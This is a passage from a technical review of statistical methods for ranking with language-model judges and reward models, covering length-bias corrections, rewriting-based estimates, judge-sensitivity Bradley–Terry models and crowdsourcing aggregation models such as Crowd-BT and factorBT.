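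Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the right average effect under two conditions. The side effects must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature under study. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition, since GPT-4o did it almost every time, whatever else it was changing. Length is a harder case because a model may add useful facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The long version would then contain more information, and rewriting twice would not cancel the difference.

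Adding empty clauses, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids this problem but measures only how much credit a judge gives for elaboration without content. When one real answer is longer than another, it usually contains an extra example, caveat or explanation, which the judge may treat differently. Using the measured coefficient to correct the scores of ordinary answers therefore assumes that the judge gives the same undeserved credit per unit of length for this material as for empty clauses.

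### Checking the correction against trusted comparisons

If nobody can produce equivalent versions, trusted verdicts on a small number of pairs, called anchors, can at least show whether the length correction helps. In the procedure Xu and colleagues call a *trusted-anchor gate*, the evaluator gets these verdicts from people or a stronger judge, then ranks all the answers with and without the correction. The evaluator uses the corrected ranking only if it agrees with the anchors at least as often as the uncorrected one.

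The first version of the paper tested the gate with 60 anchors on pools in which length was either irrelevant to quality or a real part of it. Where length was irrelevant, the gate turned on the correction in 80 percent of pools. Average recall was 0.82, compared with 0.50 for never correcting and 0.90 for always making the right choice. Where length was part of quality, the gate never turned on the correction. Recall stayed at 0.48, while correcting every pool would have reduced it to 0.02.

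The gate's error rate depends on the anchors on which the two rankings disagree, because the others count equally for both. Suppose the rankings disagree on 12 of 40 anchors, and the better ranking is right about each disagreement with probability 0.7. If the correction is harmful, the gate still applies it 12 percent of the time. If the correction is helpful, the gate rejects it 4 percent of the time. The rates differ because the gate applies the correction when the rankings tie. With 18 disagreements among 60 anchors, the rates fall to 6 and 2 percent. When the rankings rarely disagree, the gate is much less reliable, but the choice between them also matters less.

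Xu and colleagues estimate that 40 anchors cost about $0.14, ten times the $0.014 cost of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons for one pool. But a decision based on these anchors can be reused for many pools of the same kind. Including the anchors, each pool costs $0.154 if the decision is used for one pool, $0.028 if it is used for ten, and $0.0154 if it is used for a hundred. GPT-5.1, which needs no correction, costs about $0.28 per pool. These figures are based on July 2026 prices and short answers, and they assume that length relates to quality in the same way in every pool that reuses the decision.

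The comparison with GPT-5.1 also overstates how well the cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, performs. The reported recall is 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.93 for GPT-5.1. But GPT-4o-mini reached 0.89 after about 200 comparisons, which an algorithm had concentrated on answers near the cutoff for the top five, and its recall was only 0.76 with all 870 comparisons. An evaluator who didn't know the true top five couldn't have known that 200 was the best place to stop.

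A price of about a third of a cent per anchor is realistic only if another model gives the verdicts. If that model also favors long answers, as GPT-4's rankings on Nectar suggest it might, its anchors will make the uncorrected ranking look better than it is. The gate would then leave the shared bias in place. Even with perfect anchors, the gate can only apply the full correction or none. When only part of the credit for length is deserved, both rankings are wrong, and the gate selects the one that agrees more often with the anchors.

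### Replacing free qualities with shared features

A model that predicts quality from a few measured features has no free quality scores that could absorb the effect of length. Suppose that in the example A contains five correct statements, B three, C six and D three, and that quality depends only on this count. A has two more correct statements than B and leads it by 0.8, and C has three more than D and leads it by 1.2, so each correct statement is worth 0.4. C has one more than A and should lead it by 0.4, but the judge's verdicts put A ahead by 1.0. The length coefficient must therefore be 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4.

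This agrees with the estimate from rewriting C. The long answers have 4 correct statements on average and the short ones 4.5, which makes the long answers worse by 0.2. The prior set this difference to zero, so its figure of 1.2 for the bias was 0.2 too low.

Li and Xu give the exact condition for models of this type. It uses a matrix with one column for each feature and one for each connected piece of the comparison graph. The column for a piece has a 1 for every answer in that piece. The feature weights are identifiable if and only if no column is a linear combination of the others. The four answers meet this condition because their counts of correct statements (5, 3, 6 and 3) are not determined by length. If both long answers had five correct statements and both short ones had three, the count would be a linear combination of length and a constant, and the weights would not be identifiable,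 just as with free qualities.

A correct length coefficient requires passing this test and having features that capture every aspect of quality that varies with length. If the long answers explain their facts better, and no feature measures explanation, the length coefficient will include the benefit of those explanations as well as any length bias. Fan, Hou and Yu (2024), in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*, describe the assumption that features explain an item's whole score as strong, and warn that it easily leads to a wrong model.

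They propose a compromise in which the features fully explain most items, but a few items have an additional score of their own. With *n* items, *d* features and at most *k* exceptions, the model is identifiable if 2*k* + *d* + 1 is no greater than *n* and the features are not redundant. Two competing explanations have exceptions on at most 2*k* items between them, so the features alone must account for the scores of all the others. For 30 answers with two features, statement count and length, the rule allows up to 13 exceptions. The remaining 17 or more answers must have no quality that the features miss, which is plausible for answers assembled from a bank of statements but much less so for ordinary prose.

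Fan and colleagues also provide a test of whether the features explain all the scores. It can detect an answer that is much better than its features predict, and in the example the two separate estimates of 0.4 per statement offer a similar check. But neither check can detect quality that the features omit if that quality rises in step with length. If both long answers also contained useful context worth 0.5, the model would still fit all four answers perfectly and give a length coefficient of 1.4, although the judge's actual bias would be only 0.9.

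## Length bias in reward models

A reward model outputs each answer's apparent quality as a number, whereas a judge's verdicts only let us infer it. The items are again single answers. The remaining problem is to separate each number into the answer's quality and the part due to its length.

### From labels to scores

Training a reward model means reducing a loss for each pair of answers that people have compared:

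loss = −log σ( *r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected) )

where *r* is the score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns log-odds into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the other, the model has given people's choice a probability of 88 percent, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the probability is 12 percent and the loss is 2.13.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the losses. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary constant, which more comparisons of this kind cannot determine, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If a poem scores 4 and the answer to an arithmetic question scores 1, we cannot conclude that the poem is the better answer. The constants don't matter when a developer compares only answers to the same prompt.

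The same loss passes a preference for length from the labels into the scores. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. Over many such pairs, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores 0.41 more, because the log-odds of 60 percent are 0.41. The reward model has then learned people's preference correctly, including the part unrelated to quality. Other features can enter the scores in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When only one answer used list-style formatting, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time.

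Training a language model against these scores amplifies the preference. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalizes the model, with strength β, for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, the odds of writing one answer instead of another equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(score difference / β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the model initially writes the long and short answers equally often. A score difference of 0.405 multiplies the odds by about 58, so the trained model writes the long answer 98 percent of the time, although people preferred it only 60 percent of the time.

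Real models also become wordier. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), training Llama 3 8B on one reward model's preferences raised the average length of its answers from 1,967 characters to 2,404, and training it on another's raised the average to 2,438. With the same two reward models, Gemma 2 9B's average rose from 1,521 characters to 2,365 and 2,106.

### Estimating the credit for length

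Huang and colleagues correct the scores without new labels or retraining. They assume that

score = quality + *b*(length)

where *b* can be any function that changes slowly with length. Their simpler estimate of *b* at a given length is the average score of all answers of about that length. The corrected difference between two answers is the difference in their scores minus the difference between these local averages.

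Suppose P and Q answer the same prompt. P has 1,000 characters and scores 2.0, while Q has 400 characters and scores 1.5. The collection also contains answers to other prompts:

| | | Q | | | P | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 | 400 | 500 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Score | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The three answers around P average 1.6 and the three around Q average 0.7, so the estimated credit for P's extra length is 0.9. Subtracting that from P's lead of 0.5 leaves P 0.4 behind Q, so Q is the better answer.

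The width of the neighborhood is hard to choose. A wide one blurs the curve, while a narrow one contains too few answers. Averages are also biased at the ends of the range, where all of an answer's neighbors lie on one side. The main version of the method therefore replaces the average with a locally weighted regression:

1. For an answer of length ℓ, take a fixed fraction of the collection, choosing the answers closest to ℓ in length. Let *D* be the distance to the furthest of them.
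2. Give an answer at distance *t* the weight (1 − (*t*/*D*)³)³.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores with these weights. Its height at ℓ is the estimated credit.
4. Repeat this for every answer, then reduce the weight of answers whose scores lie far from the fitted curve and fit again, three times in all.
5. Subtract the difference between two answers' credits from the difference between their scores.

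If *D* is 200 characters in the example, neighbors 100 characters away get a weight of 0.67. The first round of fitting gives credits of 1.66 for P and 0.81 for Q, which puts Q ahead by 0.34. Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores this way in 30 seconds on one processor.

### What the curve removes

The correction is right only if the average true quality of answers is the same at every length, though individual answers may differ. If average quality does vary with length, the correction removes real differences in quality along with the bias, as the linear corrections for judges do.

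Suppose that, in the example, answers of about 1,000 characters really are better than those of about 400 by 0.6 on average. Then only 0.3 of the estimated 0.9 is bias, and P should keep a lead of 0.2, but the correction subtracts the full 0.9 and puts Q ahead.

Pooling prompts requires a further assumption, since the scores also contain each prompt's constant. Suppose all answers are equally good and the reward model is indifferent to length. Factual questions get answers of about 400 characters that score about 0, and essay prompts get answers of about 1,000 characters that score about 3, only because the constants differ. The pooled curve rises by 3 points over 600 characters, so the correction takes a point off an essay for being 200 characters longer than another on the same prompt. Huang and colleagues state their assumption for differences between two answers to one prompt, where the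 constants cancel, but they fit the curve to the scores themselves. Fitting differences in score to differences in length within each prompt would avoid the problem, as they do when applying the method to GPT-4's verdicts.

### Three tests of the correction

RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A reward model's score is its average percentage accuracy over four subsets (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models for length bias and compared their method to a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character.

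| Correction | Average gain | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 2.18 | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Local average | 2.29 | 8.34 | 2.73 |
| Weighted regression | 2.93 | 9.01 | 1.03 |
| Fixed penalty, then regression | 3.11 | 9.22 | 1.02 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points includes the effect of a fixed penalty. Regression alone lowered the scores of five models, and regression combined with the penalty lowered four. Losses were larger among 46 language models whose training lets them serve indirectly as reward models. Regression raised their scores by 1.6 points on average but lowered one model's score by 3.7 points, and local averaging lowered Qwen 1.5 72B's score from 71.5 to 49.9.

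Huang and colleagues analyze only one subset, Chat Hard, separately. Models with a stronger preference for length gained more there (a correlation of 0.76). But the shorter answer is correct 90 percent of the time on Chat Hard and 60 percent of the time on RewardBench as a whole, so almost any correction that lowers the scores of long answers should help. These figures also mean that average quality falls with length in this benchmark, so the curve understates the bias. Consistent with this, subtracting 1.4 times the estimated credit gave a slightly higher average gain, of 3.14 points. The results are good evidence that many reward models give too much credit for length, but weak evidence that the method removes the right amount on ordinary prompts.

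For the second test, eight reward models with a clear length bias ranked 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. Regression raised the average rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's February 2024 ranking from 0.85 to 0.95, about as much as AlpacaEval's own correction did. Against the larger August ranking, the average rose only from 0.89 to 0.90, and the correlation fell for two of the eight reward models. Regression also made win rates harder to manipulate by asking for concise or verbose answers. A measure of how much such prompts changed the win rates fell from 21–38 percent to 9–12 percent.

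The third test used corrected scores for training. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote five answers to about 60,000 prompts, and two reward models picked the best and worst of each five as a training pair. With corrected scores, Llama's answers averaged about 1,860 characters instead of more than 2,400. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 7 to 10 points higher than with the original scores, but only 1 to 4 points higher than with the fixed penalty. Average results on eight other benchmarks were also 1 to 3 points higher, but still below those of the models before this training. These benchmarks matter more than the win rates, because the win rates are already corrected for length.

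### When a correction passes its test and still fails

A correlation of zero between score and length across all prompts can hide errors within individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied the regression to five reward models, which reduced the average size of this pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest models then favored shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all five models favored longer answers after the correction, and the four strongest did so more than before. When one corrected model chose the best of several solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. We would expect this pattern if the pooled curve partly reflected differences between prompts.

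Correcting too strongly for length also reduces accuracy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes retraining a reward model with a strong correction based on length alone. Accuracy fell by 41 points to 46 percent on the easy pairs of RM-Bench, where style favors the better answer, and reached 72 percent on the hard pairs, where style favors the worse answer. The strength of the correction came from a different method and was not tuned for length, so the result shows overcorrection and is not a fair test of length penalties.

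Even a length correction of the right size may redirect training towards another feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty on each token. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. One plausible reason is that short answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

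Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends partly on which answers the language model tends to write before training. They therefore recommend training at least two different models against the corrected scores, or using the scores to select among the models' answers, and then measuring length, correctness, confidence and flattery.

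### Measuring the effect by rewriting

Comparing an answer with a longer or shorter rewrite of itself avoids the assumption that long and short answers are equally good on average. It also removes the prompt's constant, which both versions share. Language models tend to polish whatever they rewrite, so the earlier remedy of comparing two rewrites, without the original, applies here too.

Reber and colleagues tested this remedy on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to remove the opening vowel, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the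 correct answer of zero. Across the whole data set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimates from single rewrites and from plain averages became less accurate as typos increased.

Comparing plain averages means subtracting the average score of short answers from that of long ones, which is the local-average method with only two lengths. For the reward models Reber and colleagues examined, this gave a much larger length effect than rewriting twice did, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Huang and colleagues also corrected one of these models, FsfairX, so the curve they subtracted may have partly reflected quality.

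Rewriting twice can also understate the effect. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, its longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.163. Comparing the longer rewrite with the shortened version instead of the original reduces the estimated effect from 0.040 to 0.010. But the shortened version still contained explanations that the original lacked, so this comparison covers a smaller change in length.

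The method also assumes that side effects are the same in both directions, but the later *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. GPT-5-mini rated its direct rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature and 8.0 when they removed one. Guiding the rewriter with evidence narrowed the gap, with ratings of 9.6 and 9.3. These ratings measure the overall quality of the rewrites, so they do not show how much any estimate of bias would change.

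Rewriting could help decide how much of the fitted curve to subtract. Huang and colleagues allow a partial correction, which multiplies the estimated credit by a constant before subtracting it. If rewrites showed that only a third of the credit in the example came from length itself, subtracting 0.3 instead of 0.9 would leave P ahead by 0.2, as it should be. The rewrites would still have to leave the quality of the content unchanged.

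People may want a feature that rewriting shows graders favor, so the effect is not necessarily a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human verdicts on double rewrites, with 100 pairs for each of five features. Four reward models and three judges preferred the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of the pairs testing structure. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

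Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to exaggerate one feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and results on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, because the original models had not favored either feature more than people did and the extra training biased them against both.

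## Judges that differ in sensitivity to quality

Position and length preferences add something to an answer's log-odds of winning, whatever its quality. Judges also differ in how strongly they respond to quality itself. Xu, Tan and colleagues represent this by giving each judge *k* a sensitivity *a*, so that the log-odds that it prefers item *i* to item *j* are

*a*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

The items are whole language models, and all the judges share one set of quality scores. If every judge's sensitivity is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

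### How agreement reveals sensitivity

Suppose two judges compare three models on many questions. The table shows how often each judge prefers the first model in each pair, with the log-odds in parentheses.

| | A against B | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 88% (2.0) | 73% (1.0) |
| Judge 2 | 62% (0.5) | 56% (0.25) |

On both pairs, judge 1's log-odds are four times judge 2's. The quality gap is the same for both judges, so it cancels when we divide their log-odds, and judge 1 must be four times as sensitive. We can work this out without knowing any correct answers, but we need both judges, because a win rate of 56 percent could come from an insensitive judge or from two models of nearly equal quality.

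The second pair also tests the model, because no two sensitivities could produce a ratio of 4 on one pair and 0.5 on the other. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add terms for disagreements of that kind.

Sensitivity measures how closely a judge's verdicts agree with the ranking fitted to the whole panel, and Xu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of correctness. If one judge detects a bug that all the others miss, its verdicts on that code will lower its estimated sensitivity.

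### What an insensitive judge contributes

In an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, each verdict pulls the winner's score up and the loser's down, and less probable verdicts pull harder. The judge-aware fit multiplies this pull by the judge's sensitivity, so a verdict from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.05 has a fortieth of the effect of an equally improbable verdict from a judge with a sensitivity of 2. These weights follow from the likelihood, so nobody has to choose them.

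Suppose judge 1 has sensitivity 2 and judge 2 has sensitivity 0.5. For closely matched items, the information in a verdict grows with the square of the sensitivity, so 16 verdicts from judge 2 are needed to match one from judge 1. For very unequal items, the less sensitive judge can be more useful. If the quality gap is 3, judge 1 picks the better item 99.8 percent of the time, which makes the order clear but hardly distinguishes a gap of 3 from a gap of 4. Judge 2 picks it 82 percent of the time, and each of its verdicts carries almost four times as much information about the size of the gap.

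Ignoring these differences can still produce the right ranking. Whoever is judging, the better of two items is more likely to beat any third item. If every judge sees every pair equally often, the better item therefore collects more wins in the long run, and the ordinary model ranks it higher. However, the ordinary model needs more verdicts to rank the items correctly, and it misestimates the sizes of the gaps between them.

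The ordinary model can even rank items in the wrong order when judges see different pairs. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 and C is better than B by 1.0. Judge 1 compares only A with B and prefers A with log-odds of 1.0. Judge 2 compares only C with B and prefers C with log-odds of 0.5. The ordinary model then puts A ahead of C by 0.5, although C is better than A by 0.5.

### Scale and sign

Xu and colleagues prove that the probabilities for every pair and every judge determine the scores up to a shift and a common scale, and the sensitivities up to a common factor. For example, doubling all the scores and halving all the sensitivities changes no prediction. In the proof, each judge's log-odds determine the quality gaps up to one factor, which must be the same for all the judges because they share the same scores.

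The theorem requires at least two items to have different scores. If all the items were equally good, every judge would choose at random between them, so the verdicts would contain no information about sensitivity.

Xu and colleagues select one solution by requiring the scores to sum to zero and the logarithms of the sensitivities to sum to zero. A judge's sensitivity therefore depends on which other judges are in the panel. In the pool of eight judges mentioned at the start, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had the highest sensitivity, 3.5. If we drop the least sensitive judge, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, and rescale the others, Kimi's sensitivity falls to about 2.3 even though its verdicts have not changed.

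The common factor can also be negative. Reversing the sign of every score and every sensitivity leaves the predictions unchanged, so a ranking with judges who prefer better answers fits the verdicts exactly as well as the reverse ranking with judges who prefer worse ones. Xu and colleagues choose between these solutions by requiring every sensitivity to be positive. If most of the panel prefers the worse answers, the model returns a reversed ranking and classifies these judges as sensitive to quality.

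The model doesn't allow negative sensitivities, so if one judge on an otherwise good panel tends to prefer worse answers, its estimated sensitivity is near zero and it looks the same as a judge that guesses. One judge in the real data, GLM 4.5 Air, had an estimated sensitivity of about zero, and Xu and colleagues left it out because it made the confidence intervals numerically unstable.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for human workers but allows sensitivities from −1 to 1. The model reverses the verdicts of a worker who reliably picks the worse item, so those verdicts still provide useful evidence. Choosing between the two mirror-image solutions still requires an outside assumption, such as that most workers are right.

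### Which comparisons are enough

The theorem assumes that every judge may see every pair. In their main analysis, Yu and colleagues make the weaker assumption that each judge's own comparison graph is connected. For the judge-aware model, it is enough that one judge has a connected graph and every other judge has compared at least one pair of unequal quality.

To see why, we fix the first judge's sensitivity at any value. Its comparisons then determine all the scores up to an additive constant. To find any other judge's sensitivity, we take a pair with a known, nonzero quality gap and divide the judge's log-odds for that pair by the gap.

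When the judges' sensitivities are unknown, a connected pooled graph does not guarantee that the items can be ranked. In the earlier example, judge 1 compared A with B and judge 2 compared C with B, so the pooled graph connects all three items, but at least two explanations fit the results perfectly. If both judges have a sensitivity of 2, A leads B by 0.5 and C leads B by only 0.25, so A is the best of the three. If judge 2's sensitivity is 0.5 and judge 1's is still 2, C leads B by 1.0 and is the best.

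One more comparison solves the problem. Suppose judge 2 also compares A with B and prefers A with log-odds of 0.25. Given a sensitivity of 2 for judge 1, the quality gap between A and B is 0.5. Judge 2's sensitivity is therefore 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so C is the best.

| Judge 1 compares | Judge 2 compares | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C | A–B | Identifiable if A and B differ |
| A–B | B–C | Not identifiable |
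| A–B, B–C | B–C, C–D | Identifiable if B and C differ |
| A–B, C–D | B–C, D–A | Identifiable for almost all qualities |

The last two designs work even though neither judge's comparisons connect all four items. In the third, the shared pair B–C gives the ratio of the sensitivities, which puts each judge's other pair on the same scale. In the fourth, the judges share no pair, but the four quality gaps must add up to zero around the cycle, which determines the ratio unless judge 1's two gaps cancel.

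As with graders that stretch the scale, the shared pair should have a clear quality gap. If a judge with a sensitivity of 1 gives 400 verdicts on a pair with a known gap of 0.1, the standard error of its estimated sensitivity is about 1.0, so the estimate is useless. With a gap of 2, the standard error is about 0.08. These calculations assume the judges have no position effect, which can distort estimated sensitivity, as the next section explains.

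Before fitting their real data, Xu and colleagues checked that the pooled graph was connected. That check would not have detected the failure in the second row, but the failure is unlikely in their data, where thousands of comparisons cover many pairs. They also refitted the model with the same number of comparisons concentrated on fewer pairs. With just enough pairs to connect the graph, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.61 with the full-data ranking. Doubling the number of pairs raised the correlation to 0.82, and it stayed between 0.82 and 0.91 with up to ten times as many pairs.

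### Results on simulated and real panels

In the simulations described earlier, only the judge-aware intervals kept their coverage near 95 percent. Those simulations had 10 to 100 items, 5 to 20 judges and up to 200,000 comparisons. Every judge was equally likely to see every pair, so the ordinary model would still have ranked the items correctly with enough comparisons. Its coverage was poor partly because it treats every sensitivity as 1, which can stretch or shrink the whole scale of scores.

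The same caution applies to interval widths in real data. Xu and colleagues had 18 judges compare answers from 45 language models in 36,000 comparisons. The average 95 percent interval was 0.185 wide in the judge-aware fit and 0.211 in the ordinary one, and they interpret the narrower intervals as greater precision. But the judge-aware scores also covered a narrower range, 1.84 between the best and worst models instead of 2.21, so the judge-aware intervals were slightly wider relative to that range. The two fits ranked the models very similarly, and no model moved by more than four places.

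People have voted on the same models in Chatbot Arena, so their votes provide an outside standard. For 20 models, the judge-aware ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.996, compared with 0.970 for the ordinary model's ranking. The judge-aware fit also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as expected from its reputation at the time. But its lead over Anthropic's Claude v1 was only 0.003, and both scores had intervals about 0.43 wide.

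The largest gain came from the pool of eight judges that Xu and colleagues assembled, six of which they considered weaker and two strong. Modeling sensitivity raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference ranking came from the judge-aware model fitted to all the data, so the test favors that model.

The two judges chosen as strong had the highest estimated sensitivities, 3.5 and 2.9, but one of the supposedly weaker judges, Qwen3 235B, was close at 2.8. Both strong judges come from Moonshot AI. If they agree because of similar training, that agreement will still raise their estimated sensitivity to quality.

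Estimated sensitivities were fairly stable between MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers with preference ratings, but Llama 4 Scout's rose from 0.09 to 0.80 and Mixtral 8x7B's fell from 0.79 to 0.12. Larger judges were not reliably more sensitive. On MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had a sensitivity of 1.80, while a DeepSeek model almost a hundred times larger had 1.13. An evaluator who can collect only a few comparisons should also limit the number of judges. When Xu and colleagues spread a small number of comparisons over more judges, the ranking could get worse because there was less data on each judge.

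### Using stated probabilities

A verdict gives only the direction of a preference. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, instead use the probability that a judge assigns to each answer being better, which they calculate from the model's internal scores for its possible next words. Their method, BT-σ, averages the probabilities from the two display orders to remove position preference, then fits them with log-odds of

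(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) / σₖ

A judge's σ is the reciprocal of its sensitivity, so the probabilities from a judge with a large σ have little influence on the ranking. The items here are single texts. A judge may give the same verdict every time it compares the same two texts. Repeating the question would then not show how strong its preference is, but its stated probability might. The method needs access to a model's internal scores, so Qian and colleagues used eight open-weight judges with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

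On SummEval's news summaries, BT-σ's rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with human ratings. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same probabilities with equal sensitivities reached 0.494, and a fit to plain verdicts reached 0.473. Most of the gain over equal sensitivities came from coherence ratings, where the correlation rose from 0.539 to 0.574. On Topical-Chat's dialogue responses, the overall correlation rose from 0.585 to 0.599.

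The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. Google's Gemma 2 9B alone reached 0.504 on SummEval with equal weighting of its probabilities, and 0.637 on Topical-Chat with plain verdicts. An evaluator without human ratings would not have known to choose it. Still, these results show that the weaker judges hurt the ranking somewhat even with weighting by sensitivity.

Across the eight judges on SummEval, estimated sensitivity (σ) correlated at 0.72 with agreement with people, but at 0.90 with internal consistency, measured by how rarely a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that always prefers longer summaries is perfectly consistent by this measure, even when the longer summary is worse. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without outside labels, their method cannot tell a consistently biased majority of judges from a correct minority.

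### Label flipping and irrelevant features

Older models, designed for paid human workers, treat unreliability differently. In Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, each worker has a probability η of agreeing with the true preference. If *p* is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that item *i* beats item *j*, the worker prefers *i* with probability

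η*p* + (1 − η)(1 − *p*)

A perfect worker has an η of 1. A worker who guesses has an η of 0.5, and their answers have no effect on the model's estimates. A worker with an η of 0 always reports the opposite preference, so the model reverses their answers.

Flipping and low sensitivity have different effects on easy pairs. When the quality gap is 1, a worker with an η of 0.8 picks the better item 64 percent of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 does so 62 percent of the time. When the gap is 5, the worker reaches 80 percent, because one answer in five is flipped, while the judge reaches 92 percent. Therefore, only pairs with large gaps can be used to tell which model is right. Xu and colleagues argue that language models rarely behave like adversarial workers and differ mainly in how well they detect small differences. On SummEval, Crowd-BT's correlation with human ratings was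 0.484, lower than BT-σ's, but Crowd-BT used plain verdicts while BT-σ used probabilities.

Crowd-BT has the same mirror-image problem, since replacing every η with 1 − η and reversing all the scores changes no prediction. Chen and colleagues start the fitting with every η at 1, assuming that most workers are good. If that assumption is doubtful, they recommend setting the starting values from a few pairs with known answers.

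A worker who always clicks on the left is predictable, but Crowd-BT treats them as guessing because their clicks are unrelated to quality. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) introduces factorBT for such cases. The model assumes that each answer depends on quality with some probability, and otherwise on irrelevant features such as screen position or page design. For example, a worker might judge the content 70 percent of the time and otherwise click on the left. This distraction is as common on easy pairs as on close ones, whereas a constant position effect on the log-odds scale changes fewer answers on easy pairs.

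Bugakova and colleagues added artificial workers who always chose the first text to a set of human judgments about reading difficulty. Of the methods they compared, only factorBT kept its accuracy stable as the artificial workers grew to equal the real ones in number. On search results, they added both workers who always clicked on the left and workers who always chose one search engine. Crowd-BT was then more stable than factorBT, and they could not explain why.

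Shejole and colleagues compared all these approaches on two sets of human judgments, one about which of two people looks older and the other about which of two texts is harder to read. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Model | Age | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 79.0 | 68.0 |
| factorBT | 79.2 | 69.5 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2 | 70.0 |
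| Sensitivity from −1 to 1 | 79.2 | 69.6 |

The three worker models performed almost identically, and only slightly better than the ordinary model. The age data had already been filtered to remove workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added enough artificial bad workers to the age data to make up 44 percent of the total, the ordinary model's accuracy fell substantially. The sensitivity model held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and factorBT. In simulations without adversarial workers, the sensitivity model and Crowd-BT became somewhat less accurate when there were too few comparisons to estimate each worker's reliability.

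## How position preference passes for poor judgment

Xu and colleagues described the verdicts of their least sensitive judge, the Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, as close to random noise. But this judge, the DeepSeek model from the section on position preference, chose the first answer in more than 99 percent of its verdicts on swapped pairs, whereas a judge that guessed would choose it about half the time. When Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model without a position effect, the judge ranked 17th of 18 for sensitivity.

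In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues show that such a model confuses two kinds of judge: those that cannot tell good answers from bad, and those that can but also favor a position. They reanalyzed 65,208 verdicts that Xu and colleagues had released from four data sets: Xu and colleagues' own collection of answers from 45 models, UltraFeedback, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The items are again whole models.

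Among the eight judges in the pool, those that leaned more towards one position almost always had a lower published sensitivity (a rank correlation of −0.98). Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, with a sensitivity of 3.5, chose one position 8 percentage points more often than the other. For Mixtral 8x7B, with a sensitivity of 0.45, the gap was 95 points. The correlation doesn't show which causes which. Position preference may lower the estimated sensitivity, but a judge that really is insensitive also leans more, because quality outweighs position in fewer of its verdicts.

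### How the loss arises

Suppose a judge has sensitivity *a* and position effect *b*, and one answer is better than another by *x*. The judge prefers the better answer with log-odds of *ax* + *b* when it comes first and *ax* − *b* when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, the average probability of preferring it is

*m*(*x*) = ½[σ(*ax* + *b*) + σ(*ax* − *b*)]

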